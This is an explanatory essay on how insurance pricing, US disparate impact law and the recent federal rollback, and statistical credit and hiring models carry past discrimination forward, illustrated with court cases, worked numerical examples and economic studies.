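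For smokers the new price is 0.241 × 0.448 + 0.167 × 0.552 = 0.200. Smokers still pay more than non-smokers, but the difference falls from 0.053 to 0.016, which is closer to what smoking adds to claims within each sex. The new prices cover only 110.77 of the 112 claims that occurred, but the insurer can correct this by raising the weight on women from 44.8% to 48.3%. It has to know its customers' sex or race to do any of this.

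The formula solves a real problem. Bayes Business School's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* describes motor insurance data in which ordinary models would overcharge young members of one ethnic minority through proxies. But the formula does not adjust for a true risk factor that injustice has shaped. Suppose a car parked on the street costs an insurer $1,200 a year and a car in a garage costs $800, whoever owns it. Because landlords and lenders once kept group B out of the better districts, 60% of its members park on the street, compared with 20% of group A. Expected cost depends only on parking, so μ(x, d) is the same for both groups when they park in the same place, and averaging over the groups leaves the price unchanged. Members of group A pay $880 on average and members of group B $1,040.

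Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not seek to correct historical or current injustices, and that it would stay the same if the words "woman" and "man" were swapped in their example. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022), by the same four authors, objects to a rule that would go further and require prices to be statistically independent of the protected trait. The factors excluded by such a rule would depend on each company's customers, so one insurer might have to drop a factor that its competitor could keep.

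It would also move prices away from risk. In *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026) proved that an insurer can make the racial or sexual make-up of its price classes only so similar while still charging everyone according to risk. Beyond that limit, it has to put people with different risks into the same class. In the parking example, the difference between the groups' average premiums is 40% of the price difference between street and garage. With groups of equal size, the insurer can close that gap only by charging everybody $960, which is $160 too much for a car in a garage and $240 too little for one on the street. Some members of group B would pay the extra $160.

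## 1989 to 2026: The business necessity test and the narrowing of American disparate impact law

Colorado lets an insurer defend a rating factor by showing that it tracks losses. American employment and lending law has a similar defence, business necessity, which the Supreme Court created in *Griggs*. What a company must prove to use it has changed several times since 1989, and since 2025 federal agencies have been withdrawing from disparate impact claims.

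### Three steps and the burden of proof

A worker, tenant or borrower who claims disparate impact must first show that a particular practice excludes a larger share of a protected group than of others. The company can then justify the practice as a business necessity. If it succeeds, the claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, a practice that would serve the company's purpose with less harm to the group. The Supreme Court added this last step in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975).

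In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Court made all three steps harder for claimants. The company ran salmon canneries in Alaska each summer. Filipino and Alaska Native workers did most of the unskilled work on the canning lines, while most of the better-paid machinists, engineers and office staff were White. The two groups slept and ate separately. Justice Byron White, writing for five justices, held that to prove disparate impact the workers had to compare the people in the skilled jobs with the qualified people available to fill them, not with the cannery workers. If few nonwhite people had the skills "for reasons that are not petitioners' fault", the company's hiring methods had not caused the gap. This reasoning excludes most earlier wrongs at the first step of a claim, because a company is seldom at fault for its applicants' schooling.

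The Court also held that the company only had to produce some evidence of a business justification, which the workers then had to disprove. Any alternative they proposed had to work equally well, taking cost into account. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in dissent that the segregated canneries bore "an unsettling resemblance to aspects of a plantation economy".

Congress reversed much of this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which put the burden of proving business necessity back on employers. The Act did not define the term but referred courts to *Griggs* and other rulings before *Wards Cove*. Those rulings had described the standard in several ways, some stricter than others. The Act also exempted the cannery workers' own case, so they had to go on litigating under *Wards Cove*.

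Housing cases follow a similar pattern under a 2013 rule of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD).

| Step | *Wards Cove* (1989) | Civil Rights Act of 1991 | HUD's 2013 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Worker proves it for each practice | Worker proves it for each practice, unless the practices can't be separated | Tenant or borrower proves it |
| Business necessity | Employer offers evidence, worker must disprove it | Employer proves it | Landlord or lender proves it |
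| Less discriminatory alternative | Worker proves it would work equally well | Worker proves it, and employer refuses to adopt it | Tenant or borrower proves it would serve the same interest |

The 1991 Act also limits how employers can correct for earlier injustice. It forbids them to adjust test scores, or to use different pass marks, according to race. An employer that knows segregated schools lowered some applicants' scores may drop or replace the test, but it may not add points to Black applicants' scores.

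### Tax credits in Dallas

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 does not mention disparate impact, and the Supreme Court did not decide whether the Act covers it until *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). The Texas agency distributed federal tax credits to developers of low-income housing. In Dallas, more than 92% of the homes built with the credits were in areas where most residents were not White. A group that helped poor families move to the suburbs argued that the agency was reinforcing segregation.

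Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for five justices, held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, but he required plaintiffs to show that a policy caused the racial imbalance. This "robust causality requirement" was meant to keep landlords and lenders from being held liable for disparities they did not create. He also wanted defendants to have room to explain the valid interests behind their policies. The trial judge later dismissed the case because the plaintiff had not tied the imbalance to a specific policy.

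When someone else's wrong explains why a rule falls harder on one group, the outcome of a claim can depend heavily on how strictly courts read "cause". In *Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park* (2018), a Virginia landlord required every adult tenant to prove lawful residence in the United States. The trial judge held that the rule excluded people for their immigration status and so had not caused a disparity against Latinos. The Fourth Circuit disagreed, by two votes to one, holding that statistics showing Latinos were about ten times as likely as others to lack legal status were enough to show causation. Under the trial judge's approach, a lender could defeat a claim by saying that low pay had excluded its Black applicants, whereas the Fourth Circuit's approach would require the lender to justify its rule.

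In 2020, HUD tried to write Kennedy's limits into its own rule. According to Financial Services Perspectives, a plaintiff would have had to prove that the policy was unnecessary and directly related to the injury. A federal court blocked the change, and HUD restored its 2013 approach in 2023 (Nixon Peabody, *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*, 2026).

### An income rule under the test

The lender in the worked example, which requires an income of $45,000, approves 500 people in group B for every 800 in group A, so group B's approval rate is 62.5% of group A's. Federal hiring guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below 80% as a sign of disparate impact, so a claim against the lender would probably pass the first step. The lender might answer, citing *Wards Cove*, that the proper comparison is among qualified applicants. If "qualified" means having an income of $45,000, the disparity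 disappears by definition, because the lender approves everyone who meets that requirement. But courts generally don't let a defendant define qualified applicants by the requirement in dispute. Even among people who would repay, group B's approval rate is about two-thirds of group A's.

The claim usually fails at business necessity. In the example, the lender would lose money on loans to people below its cutoff. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) also writes Regulation B, which applies the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 to most lenders. CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* lets a lender consider the amount of any income and how likely it is to continue. Until July 2026, the official commentary on Regulation B used a minimum income as its example of the disparate impact test. Under the commentary, such a rule might reject more women and minority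 applicants, but would probably be lawful if income had a demonstrable relationship to creditworthiness for that kind of loan.

The lender doesn't have to show that the incomes were fair. Regulation B does require a lender that uses credit history to consider an applicant's evidence that the history misrepresents her creditworthiness. An underpaid worker usually has no such evidence, because her low income does not misrepresent her ability to repay.

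Being allowed to use income does not justify every income cut-off. If the lender in the example raised its cut-off to $70,000, it would approve 200 people in group A and nobody in group B, where the highest income is $64,000. The lender could not defend the higher cut-off, because people earning $48,000 repay as often as people earning $80,000.

Searching for an alternative could also change the outcome. Suppose the rent records of the applicants the lender now refuses were more informative than in the original example, and 75% of those who would repay had a clean record, compared with 10% of those who would default.

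| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved on income alone | 800 | 500 |
| Further approvals after the rent check | 124 | 310 |
| Total approved | 924 | 810 |
| Profit on the further loans | $80,000 | $200,000 |

Group B's approval rate rises to 88% of group A's, and the lender earns $280,000 more before paying for the 700 checks, so it comes out ahead unless they cost over $400 each. A lender that refused to make the change would have trouble defending its old rule. Regulation B allows the change because a lender need not consider income at all. But the borrower has to find the alternative, which is difficult in practice because the lender holds the data needed to test it.

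### Remedies that take race into account

A lender or city that wanted to make up for earlier discrimination might prefer to consider race openly. In the example, the lender could credit members of group B with the pay they should have received. That would be direct discrimination under Regulation B, which bars lenders from considering race except where the law permits it. The Constitution similarly limits governments, and the Supreme Court has explained those limits by rejecting "societal discrimination" as a reason for racial preferences. The justices use this term for the accumulated effects of discrimination by many people over many years, as opposed to an identifiable wrong.

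Richmond, Virginia, required its main construction contractors to give at least 30% of each contract's value to minority-owned firms. Half the city's residents were Black, but minority firms had received only 0.67% of the value of its main contracts over five years. In *City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson Co.* (1989), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor held that this gap did not justify the 30% rule, because the relevant comparison was with the number of qualified minority firms, which the city didn't know. The city blamed earlier discrimination for the small number of Black-owned construction firms, but O'Connor thought that some Black people might have preferred other industries. The plan also covered Aleuts, although nobody had shown that Richmond had discriminated against them. If cities could act on such general evidence, she wrote, the result would be "a mosaic of shifting preferences based on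 inherently unmeasurable claims of past wrongs".

In a part of the opinion that only two other justices joined, O'Connor wrote that a city could act to stop local builders from excluding Black firms if it could show that the exclusion was happening and that its own spending made it a "passive participant." This comes closer to Hellman's idea of compounding than anything else in these constitutional rulings, since the city would be addressing its own part in a wrong that others began. But it requires evidence about particular builders. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, thought Richmond had plenty of evidence, including its own history of resisting school integration.

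The Court applied the same principle in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which ended the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that, outside prisons, the Court had accepted racial preferences only to remedy specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting in the North Carolina case, imagined two applicants whose families had lived in the state since the university's founding. The White applicant would be the seventh generation of his family to graduate from the university, and the Black applicant would be the first because the university had kept his family out. She argued that admissions officers need to know this history to judge what each applicant has achieved.

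Roberts allowed universities to consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected his life, provided they treat him as an individual. That can help an applicant whose story shows determination, but a similar story doesn't help a borrower in the same way. A lender wants to know whether she can repay the loan, and explaining that her employer underpaid her doesn't raise her income.

The rulings give two reasons against race-based remedies. O'Connor's worry about measurement applies to the argument about compounding, since nobody can say how much of a given applicant's low pay comes from discrimination. The other reason, unfairness to people who lose a contract or a university place, applies less to loans, because lenders do not ration them in that way.

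### The firefighters' exam in New Haven

An employer that learns its practice has a disparate impact may have to change it, but changing it because of race may be direct discrimination. New Haven, Connecticut, faced this problem after giving written and oral exams for fire department promotions in 2003. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 White candidates passed, along with 6 of 19 Black and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates. Based on the results, the city could not have promoted any Black candidates to the vacant lieutenant and captain posts. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit, and 17 White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

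In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), Justice Kennedy, writing for five justices, held that the city had discriminated directly by discarding the exam results because of the candidates' race. It could lawfully have discarded them only if it had a "strong basis in evidence" that it would lose a disparate impact case. The difference in pass rates was large enough to begin such a case. But the exam's designers had studied the jobs carefully, and the city had no strong evidence that the exam was unrelated to the work or that an equally good alternative existed.

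In her dissent, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg emphasized that in the early 1970s, Black and Hispanic people made up 30% of New Haven's population but only 3.6% of its 502 firefighters, and that few had since reached senior posts. She thought the city had good reason to doubt an exam that gave 60% of the marks to a written paper, since other cities tested command skills in simulated emergencies. Justice Antonin Scalia, who joined the majority, wrote separately that a "war between disparate impact and equal protection" would come sooner or later, because disparate impact law pushes employers to look at results by race and then act on them.

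Kennedy allowed employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. New Haven could have chosen simulations from the start, and the lender in the example can add a rent check for every applicant. *Ricci* makes it riskier to wait for the results and then undo them for one group.

### Federal changes since April 2025

On April 23, 2025, President Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of ending disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". A president cannot repeal a statute, so the order works through the agencies that write rules and bring cases.

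| Agency and subject | Action | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department, recipients of its funding | Removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules, December 2025 | Final |
| Health department, recipients of its funding | Same change, July 24, 2026 | Final |
| CFPB, credit | Removed the "effects test" from Regulation B | Final, in force since July 21, 2026, and in litigation |
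| HUD, housing | Would remove its Fair Housing Act disparate impact rules, January 2026 | Proposed |
| HUD, recipients of its funding | Would remove disparate impact from its Title VI rules, August 2026 | Proposed |
| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, jobs | Told staff in September 2025 to close charges based only on disparate impact | Enforcement policy; the statute is unchanged |

The Federal Trade Commission, which had studied insurers' credit scores in 2007, also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims in August 2026 (Berry 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

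Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans race discrimination by anyone who receives federal money. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that it forbids only intentional discrimination, and that private people cannot sue under the agencies' broader rules against disparate impact. HUD (2026) argues that those rules therefore went beyond the statute and pressure recipients into racial balancing to avoid liability. Only the agencies could enforce the rules, so removing them means nobody can bring a disparate impact case under Title VI. The health department removed its disparate impact rules without first asking for public comments, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026).

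HUD's August proposal would also delete a rule requiring a recipient that has discriminated to take affirmative action "to overcome the effects of prior discrimination". HUD argues that the Constitution allows a government to repair its own identified discrimination by narrow means but does not require it to. A second clause marked for deletion asks recipients that have never discriminated to overcome the effects of conditions that kept a racial group out of a program. That clause addresses societal discrimination, which the Court in *Croson* refused to accept as a basis for race-based remedies.

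For private lenders, the CFPB's rule matters most. The bureau now permits a neutral criterion regardless of its effects, unless a lender designs or applies it as a proxy to favour or disadvantage a group. An income rule adopted in good faith is therefore lawful under Regulation B, and the lender no longer has to show business necessity or consider an alternative.

CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) bases the change on the wording of the credit statute, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court had looked for language about the consequences of an act, such as "otherwise adversely affect" in Title VII, and the bureau found none in the credit statute. The bureau also worried that lenders would design their policies with race in mind to avoid liability, or would hold back from new methods whose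 effects they could not foresee.

Critics dispute the reading. The National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) argues that "on the basis of" refers to effects. Other opponents pointed to a 1976 Senate report, which said that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices and named *Griggs* as a guide. They added that Congress had rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 to limit the Act to intentional discrimination, and that lenders rarely leave evidence of intent. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the rule. The bureau has the stronger argument from the statute's words, which the Supreme Court now gives the most weight, but the critics have much better evidence of what legislators expected in 1976. One federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, has squarely held that the credit statute covers disparate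 impact, and the Supreme Court has never decided the question.

The same rule narrowed the main lawful way for lenders to address past exclusion directly. Special purpose credit programs let a lender offer loans to a class of people who would otherwise probably be refused or get worse terms, and the lender could define the class by race or sex. Since July 2026 a for-profit lender may not use race, colour, national origin or sex to define the class. To use another protected trait, such as religion or age, it must show for each borrower that she would have gone without the loan because of that trait. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing association sued to stop the changes. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) sets out their case, including the complaint that the bureau has given up tools for overcoming historical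 discrimination. It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

HUD's proposed change to its fair housing rules would have less effect than the CFPB's, because *Inclusive Communities* would still bind the courts. HUD says it wants to leave the standard to judges. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (2026) objects that the change may narrow one of the few ways left for people at risk of losing their homes to challenge structural barriers. In employment, the 1991 Act wrote the three steps into Title VII, so workers can still sue, but they can no longer expect the commission to investigate or pay for the case.

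### State law

Several states have moved the other way. In December 2025 New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules covering lending, jobs and housing, and New York wrote disparate impact into its employment discrimination law. Since January 2026 Illinois has barred employers from using artificial intelligence in hiring and other job decisions if the effect is discriminatory, whatever the employer intended. California's fair housing law, which covers home loans, requires courts to consider whether a feasible alternative would serve the lender equally well with less discriminatory effect. In September 2026 fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance promising to keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections (Smith 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

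State disparate impact laws may also be challenged in court. The 2025 executive order directed the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides them and whether they violate the Constitution. If judges accepted the constitutional argument, that would also threaten Title VII's disparate impact rule.

Whether a borrower can bring a disparate impact claim depends on the type of loan and the state. Someone refused a mortgage can bring one under the Fair Housing Act anywhere in the country. Someone refused a student or business loan needs either a state law that covers lending or a judge who rejects the CFPB's view that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't allow such claims. She might still recover nothing under that Act, because it protects a lender that followed an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes down the rule.

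## 2016 to 2026: Credit and hiring models trained on unequal records

A borrower can challenge a lender's rule more easily if she knows what it is, but many lenders have replaced simple rules, such as a minimum income, with statistical models. These models combine many facts about past customers to predict whether an applicant will repay. Employers use similar models to predict who will do well in a job or stay in it. Barocas and Selbst (2016) argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that such models can reproduce earlier discrimination even if nobody intends it, and that American employment law will often allow the result.

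The article concerned data mining, which means searching records for patterns that predict an outcome. An employer that wants "good" staff must first choose something to measure, such as sales or months before quitting, and the choice may favour one group. The software then looks for traits shared by past employees who scored well. If those scores come from managers' ratings, it will copy any bias in them. The records may also lack detail. The reputation of someone's college, for instance, may be a poor guide to her skills, and members of some protected groups attend prestigious colleges less often. An employer could in principle fix these faults with better data.

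If colleagues harass the only woman on a sales team and she sells less as a result, more accurate data would not help, because the record of her lower sales is already correct.

*Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), given to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, described some discriminatory models as "not good enough" and others as "too good". A claimant can challenge an inaccurate model by proposing a better one. But an employer can defend an accurate model as a business necessity because it predicts performance, so Title VII "would appear to bless its use". Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious way to remove the effects of past discrimination from historical data. Adjusting the results afterwards would also be legally risky, as New Haven had found with its firefighters' exam.

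Their article is still a standard reference. Kim and Eisler (2026) cite it alongside the legal scholar Sandra Mayson's claim that in a racially divided society any method of prediction will carry past inequalities into the future. Economists have since tested how far her claim holds for credit.

### What remains after a lender removes race

Suppose a lender deletes race from its records but keeps 25 yes-or-no facts, such as whether an applicant rents her home. Each fact is true of 60% of group B and 40% of group A, and the groups are the same size. A guess at an applicant's group from one fact will be right 60% of the time. Using the majority of five facts raises this to 68%, and using the majority of all 25 raises it to 85%, provided the facts vary independently within each group. Real facts are often correlated, so accuracy would rise more slowly, but each added variable can still improve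 the guess a little.

Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, calls overlapping clues to a person's race "redundant encodings". A lender can't simply delete them all, because many also help predict repayment, and there is no obvious point at which a useful variable becomes too closely correlated with race.

Mortgage records contain many clues to a borrower's race or ethnicity. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2020) tried to predict which American borrowers were Black or Hispanic from facts such as income, credit score, loan size and state. Given one Black or Hispanic borrower and one other borrower, their best model correctly identified the Black or Hispanic borrower about 75% of the time.

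### Machine learning and mortgage prices

That study's main purpose was to find out who gains when lenders adopt more flexible models. It used 9.4 million mortgages from 2009 to 2013 and counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within three years. The four economists fitted two models to 70% of the loans and tested them on the rest. The traditional model adds up a weight for each characteristic, while the random forest averages many decision trees, so it can pick up combinations. For example, a low income might matter much more when the deposit is also small. Neither model included race. On the test loans, the random forest explained about 14% more of the variation in default.

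A more accurate model tends to spread out borrowers' predicted risks. If the old model gives two people a 2% chance of default, the new one may give one of them 1% and the other 3%. The average stays the same, but one person gains and the other loses. In an article for VoxEU, the economists reported that about 65% of White and Asian borrowers looked less risky under the random forest, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

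They then simulated a competitive market in which lenders used each model to approve and price loans. The interest rates below are given in percentage points above or below the average for the period.

| Borrowers | Approved, old model | Approved, random forest | Interest rate, old model | Interest rate, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.4% | 93.3% | −0.108 | −0.123 |
| White non-Hispanic | 90.3% | 91.1% | −0.083 | −0.090 |
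| White Hispanic | 85.6% | 86.4% | −0.031 | −0.008 |
| Black | 77.7% | 79.3% | +0.022 | +0.060 |

Under the random forest, approvals rose in every group, and most among Black applicants. But the interest rate gap between Black and White non-Hispanic borrowers grew from about 0.105 to 0.150 percentage points, or roughly from $210 to $300 a year on a $200,000 mortgage. Part of this increase comes from the additional approvals, because borrowers whom only one model would approve pay at least 0.7 points above average. Among borrowers whom both models approved, Black and Hispanic borrowers paid about 0.01 points more under the random forest, while White and Asian borrowers paid 0.02 points less.

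Fuster and colleagues tested whether the random forest produced these differences by inferring borrowers' race. Adding race to the traditional model improved its accuracy by less than a tenth as much as switching to the random forest did. Most of the improvement from switching came from combinations of income, credit score and other permitted variables that predict default regardless of race. A ban on proxies for race would therefore remove little of the disparity. The economists mention historic injustice as one possible reason why the groups differ on those variables, but they could not measure its contribution with their data.

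### Credit files with little in them

Some of the disparity in lending comes from poor information. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, combined credit reports for 50 million Americans with property records, details of mortgage lenders and marketing data about the same people. They measured how well a common credit score predicted which mortgage applicants would default. For rejected applicants, they looked at repayment of other debts, such as car loans. On a standard measure of accuracy, the score did 7% to 9% worse for minority and low-income applicants.

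Errors caused by sparse credit files can exclude good borrowers. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying. Half the applicants in a group have a 95% chance and half have a 75% chance, but their credit files are too sparse for the lender to tell the two halves apart. The lender estimates an 85% chance for everyone in the group and refuses them all. With fuller files, it would approve the half with a 95% chance.

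A better model would not help much. Blattner and Nelson fitted separate models for each group, gave minority borrowers more weight and tried advanced machine learning on hundreds of variables, but the difference in accuracy between groups barely changed. About half of that difference came from minority borrowers' credit files, which covered fewer loans, fewer years or fewer kinds of credit, or contained past defaults. A single missed payment matters more in a sparse file. Laura Blattner told Stanford HAI that one default several years ago may be of little use in predicting the future.

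To estimate the effect on approvals, the two economists needed to know how risky borderline applicants were. Banks lend more just before regulators examine how well they serve poorer neighbourhoods, so the repayment records of the extra borrowers show how borderline applicants repay. In the resulting model of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for every group cut the gaps in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants went to people whom a fully informed lender would have approved.

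Lenders could close the part of the approval gap that comes from sparse credit files if they collected more information, such as rent payments. But files are often sparse because lenders refused the applicants credit in the past, an effect Blattner and Nelson call "credit score hysteresis". The rest of the gap would remain in their calculation, which held real differences in default risk constant.

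### Childhood and repayment

Those real differences are large and appear early. In *Credit Access in the United States* (2025), Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. In 2020 the average credit score was 719 for White adults and 621 for Black adults. Even Black people whose parents were richer than 90% of American parents had about the same average score as White people whose parents were richer than only 25%.

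Actual credit scores are not equally well calibrated for both groups, unlike the scores in the worked example of the lender with an income cut-off. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next four years, compared with 47% of White people. The score therefore understated Black borrowers' risk as a group. Yet among people who did not fall behind during those years, Black people's scores had been 71 points lower on average than White people's.

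More accurate scores would reduce the first disparity and probably increase the second. Bakker and colleagues conclude that the racial gap in scores would be wider if the scores predicted repayment better. They add that, in the mortgage study by Fuster and colleagues, more information about borrowers' accounts would also have widened the gap between Black and White borrowers. This seems to conflict with Blattner and Nelson's finding that better information would narrow the approval gap. However, Bakker and colleagues cover nearly the whole population, while Blattner and Nelson cover people who applied for mortgages. Better information can also help reliable borrowers with sparse files while lowering their group's average score.

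In a revised version of the study, Bakker and colleagues report that 73% of Black people and 36% of White people had been at least 90 days late on a debt by age 30. Income and wealth accounted for at most 10% to 35% of such gaps between groups. In an experiment by other economists, giving people $1,000 a month for three years did not significantly change how often they fell behind on debts.

Where people grew up mattered more. The economists compared children whose parents moved between counties at different times, to separate the effect of a place from that of the families who live there. Children who spent longer in a county where people usually repaid their debts were more likely to repay their own, even if they earned no more as adults. The economists estimated that childhood exposure accounted for around half of the difference in late payment between hometowns. Children's behaviour moved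 towards that of people of their own race in the new county, so a Black child and a White child could grow up in the same place with different prospects.

The economists found some evidence that families and friends who can lend money help people through emergencies, and more evidence that friendships across class lines teach children how formal credit works. They found little evidence that differences in financial knowledge explain the racial gap.

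These results make the argument about compounding harder to apply to credit scores than to income. In the income example, the only earlier wrong was unfair pay. A childhood in a county with poor repayment may involve many wrongs, including housing segregation and lenders' refusals to the child's parents, but the study does not measure them or show that the county's disadvantages came from injustice. It does show that a lender cannot remove the disparity by correcting incomes for unfair pay, and that a better score would not change the credit histories people's childhoods helped produce.

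### A college's default rate

Earnest, a student loan company, scored refinancing applicants partly by their college's Cohort Default Rate, the U.S. Department of Education's published measure of how often a college's former students default on their loans. An applicant's score therefore depended partly on other people's defaults. In July 2025 the company settled an investigation by Massachusetts for $2.5 million.

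According to the settlement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest used the variable until September 2017, and it led to worse approval rates and loan terms for Black and Hispanic applicants. The state alleged that this broke the federal credit statute and therefore the state's consumer protection law. Earnest denied breaking any law but agreed to test its models for unfair effects every year. The Attorney General's Office announced that Earnest would also stop using the default rate and a rule that automatically refused applicants without at least a green card.

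A college's default rate can be accurate and still be a poor guide to one person. If 15% of a college's former students default, the variable also counts against the 85% who don't. The rate might help to predict whether an 18-year-old with no financial record will repay. People refinancing a loan usually have an income and a repayment history, so the lender has less need to judge them by their classmates. To show that the variable was worth using, Earnest would have had to compare people with the same income and repayment record who attended different colleges. If those from high-default colleges repaid just as well, using the variable was a mistake. If they repaid less often, the variable measured a real difference, some of which might come from the worse schools they attended before college and their families' smaller savings.

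The settlement left this undecided. The state alleged that Earnest's staff had picked variables and weights they thought would predict default, without firm procedures for checking, and that the company had never tested its models for disparate impact. It also alleged that Earnest built a later model partly or wholly to copy its staff's earlier decisions. Underwriters had been free to override the earlier model, for instance to offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. A model trained on such choices would preserve the underwriters' mistakes as well as any accurate judgments.

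Applicants would have had trouble learning that their college had lowered their scores. When employees denied an application, they chose the reasons from a menu, and several versions of that menu omitted educational factors. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that staff therefore sometimes chose a different reason, so an applicant who lost points because of her college could receive a letter that gave another explanation.

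### Loan terms that become part of the record

A lender also affects repayment by deciding how much to lend and on what terms. Suppose two borrowers have the same income, and a bank lends one $10,000 and the other $14,000. The second borrower falls behind on the larger instalments, and his file now contains a default he might have avoided with the smaller loan. A model trained on such files will give lower scores to people who resemble him. Removing loan size from the model does not correct this, because the default remains in the data.

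In *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination*, Majumdar, Kanubala and colleagues estimated how differences in loan terms between men and women affect repayment. Their causal model represents how sex may affect someone's circumstances, how both may affect the loan, and how all three may affect repayment. They used it to calculate what would have happened if men had received the terms that women received. In a German data set, men would have borrowed about 238 marks less, and 12% of the men who defaulted would have repaid. In data from the lender Home Credit, 2.5% of the men who defaulted would have repaid.

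Although women received smaller loans, men bore more of the harm because some of their larger loans led to default. Recalculating risk scores as though men had received women's terms improved the men's scores, especially in the German data.

The estimates are uncertain. It would be surprising if such a small reduction in a loan prevented one default in eight, and the method assumes that the researchers observed every factor that affected both terms and repayment. The study does not cover race, but the mechanism would work the same way if lenders had given Black borrowers worse terms. Bakker and colleagues doubt that this mechanism explains much of the early gap in repayment, since young people mostly fall behind on credit cards, student loans and household bills, which generally come on standard terms. Racial gaps in terms are better documented for mortgages and car loans, where loan officers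 have more discretion.

This kind of inherited disparity differs from the one in the income example because a lender can change its own terms and see whether repayment improves. A bank that has lent some customers too much, or charged them too much, is partly responsible for the default rate it later cites against them.

### Wider access and unaffordable debt

Automated lending can also reduce discrimination, because it gives loan officers fewer chances to act on prejudice. Bakker and colleagues cite one study that found 40% less discrimination at online lenders than at traditional ones. Another found racial gaps in the approval and pricing of car loans but none when the same people applied for credit cards, where algorithms made the decisions. The random forest in the mortgage study approved more applicants from every group. These findings are reasons to compare a model with the system it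 replaces, which may have been worse, before comparing it with a perfectly fair one.

More credit can also help the next generation. In *Intergenerational Mobility and Credit* (2024), Braxton, Chikhale and colleagues linked American parents' credit reports to their children's later jobs. Parents with greater access to credit spent more on childcare, and their children were better educated and earned more.

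Student loans show the risk of lending without considering repayment. Students can generally get them whatever their credit score, and in 2020 Black people aged 35 to 42 owed an average of $18,880, compared with $10,020 for White people, although Black people were less likely to have gone to college. These loans are one of the main sources of late payment among young adults, and a late payment lowers the credit score that other lenders use. Refusing students loans would also do harm, since other research cited by Bakker and colleagues found that higher student loan limits raised both educational attainment and later earnings.

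A lender that approves more disadvantaged applicants therefore does not always treat them better. If the lender in the worked example approved everyone it had refused because of the pay gap, the 60 who would default would face collection calls, and their damaged credit files might prevent them from getting another loan. Their employers' discrimination would then harm them through the approval instead of the refusal. Smaller loans or lower instalments might help some of them when neither approving nor refusing the original loan would.

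### Distance from work

Evolv, an American company that built hiring software, found that the distance between a recruit's home and workplace was one of the best predictors of whether they would soon leave. It removed the variable because it knew that residential segregation could make distance highly correlated with race. Barocas and Selbst told the commission that other companies went on using it.

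The commuting variable probably helped predict who would leave, because long commutes are tiring and expensive and people may take a job nearer home. The disparity arises because segregation helped determine who lives near the job. A more precise measure, such as travel time by bus, might improve the prediction and still disadvantage the same people.

Removing the variable costs money. Suppose 500 people from group A and 500 from group B apply for 100 jobs that all of them could do equally well. In group A, 350 live near the workplace, and in group B, 150 do. Of those who live nearby, 20% leave within a year, compared with 30% of the others, and replacing someone costs $4,000. An employer that hires only people who live nearby will take about 70 from group A and 30 from group B. If it ignores distance, it will hire about 50 from each group and lose 25 workers in the year instead of 20. The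 five extra departures cost it $20,000, or $200 per person hired.

Withholding information about some applicants from employers can harm others. Many American states and cities have stopped employers from asking about criminal convictions on application forms. *Economics, Discrimination and Inequality*, a set of lecture slides, summarises research by Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr on these laws. Applicants with a record got more calls from employers. But employers who could no longer see who had a record treated Black applicants less favourably as a group, which harmed Black applicants without a record. *The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information* describes the same risk in credit, where deleting old defaults helps the people who defaulted but may raise costs for reliable borrowers whom lenders can no longer tell apart from them.

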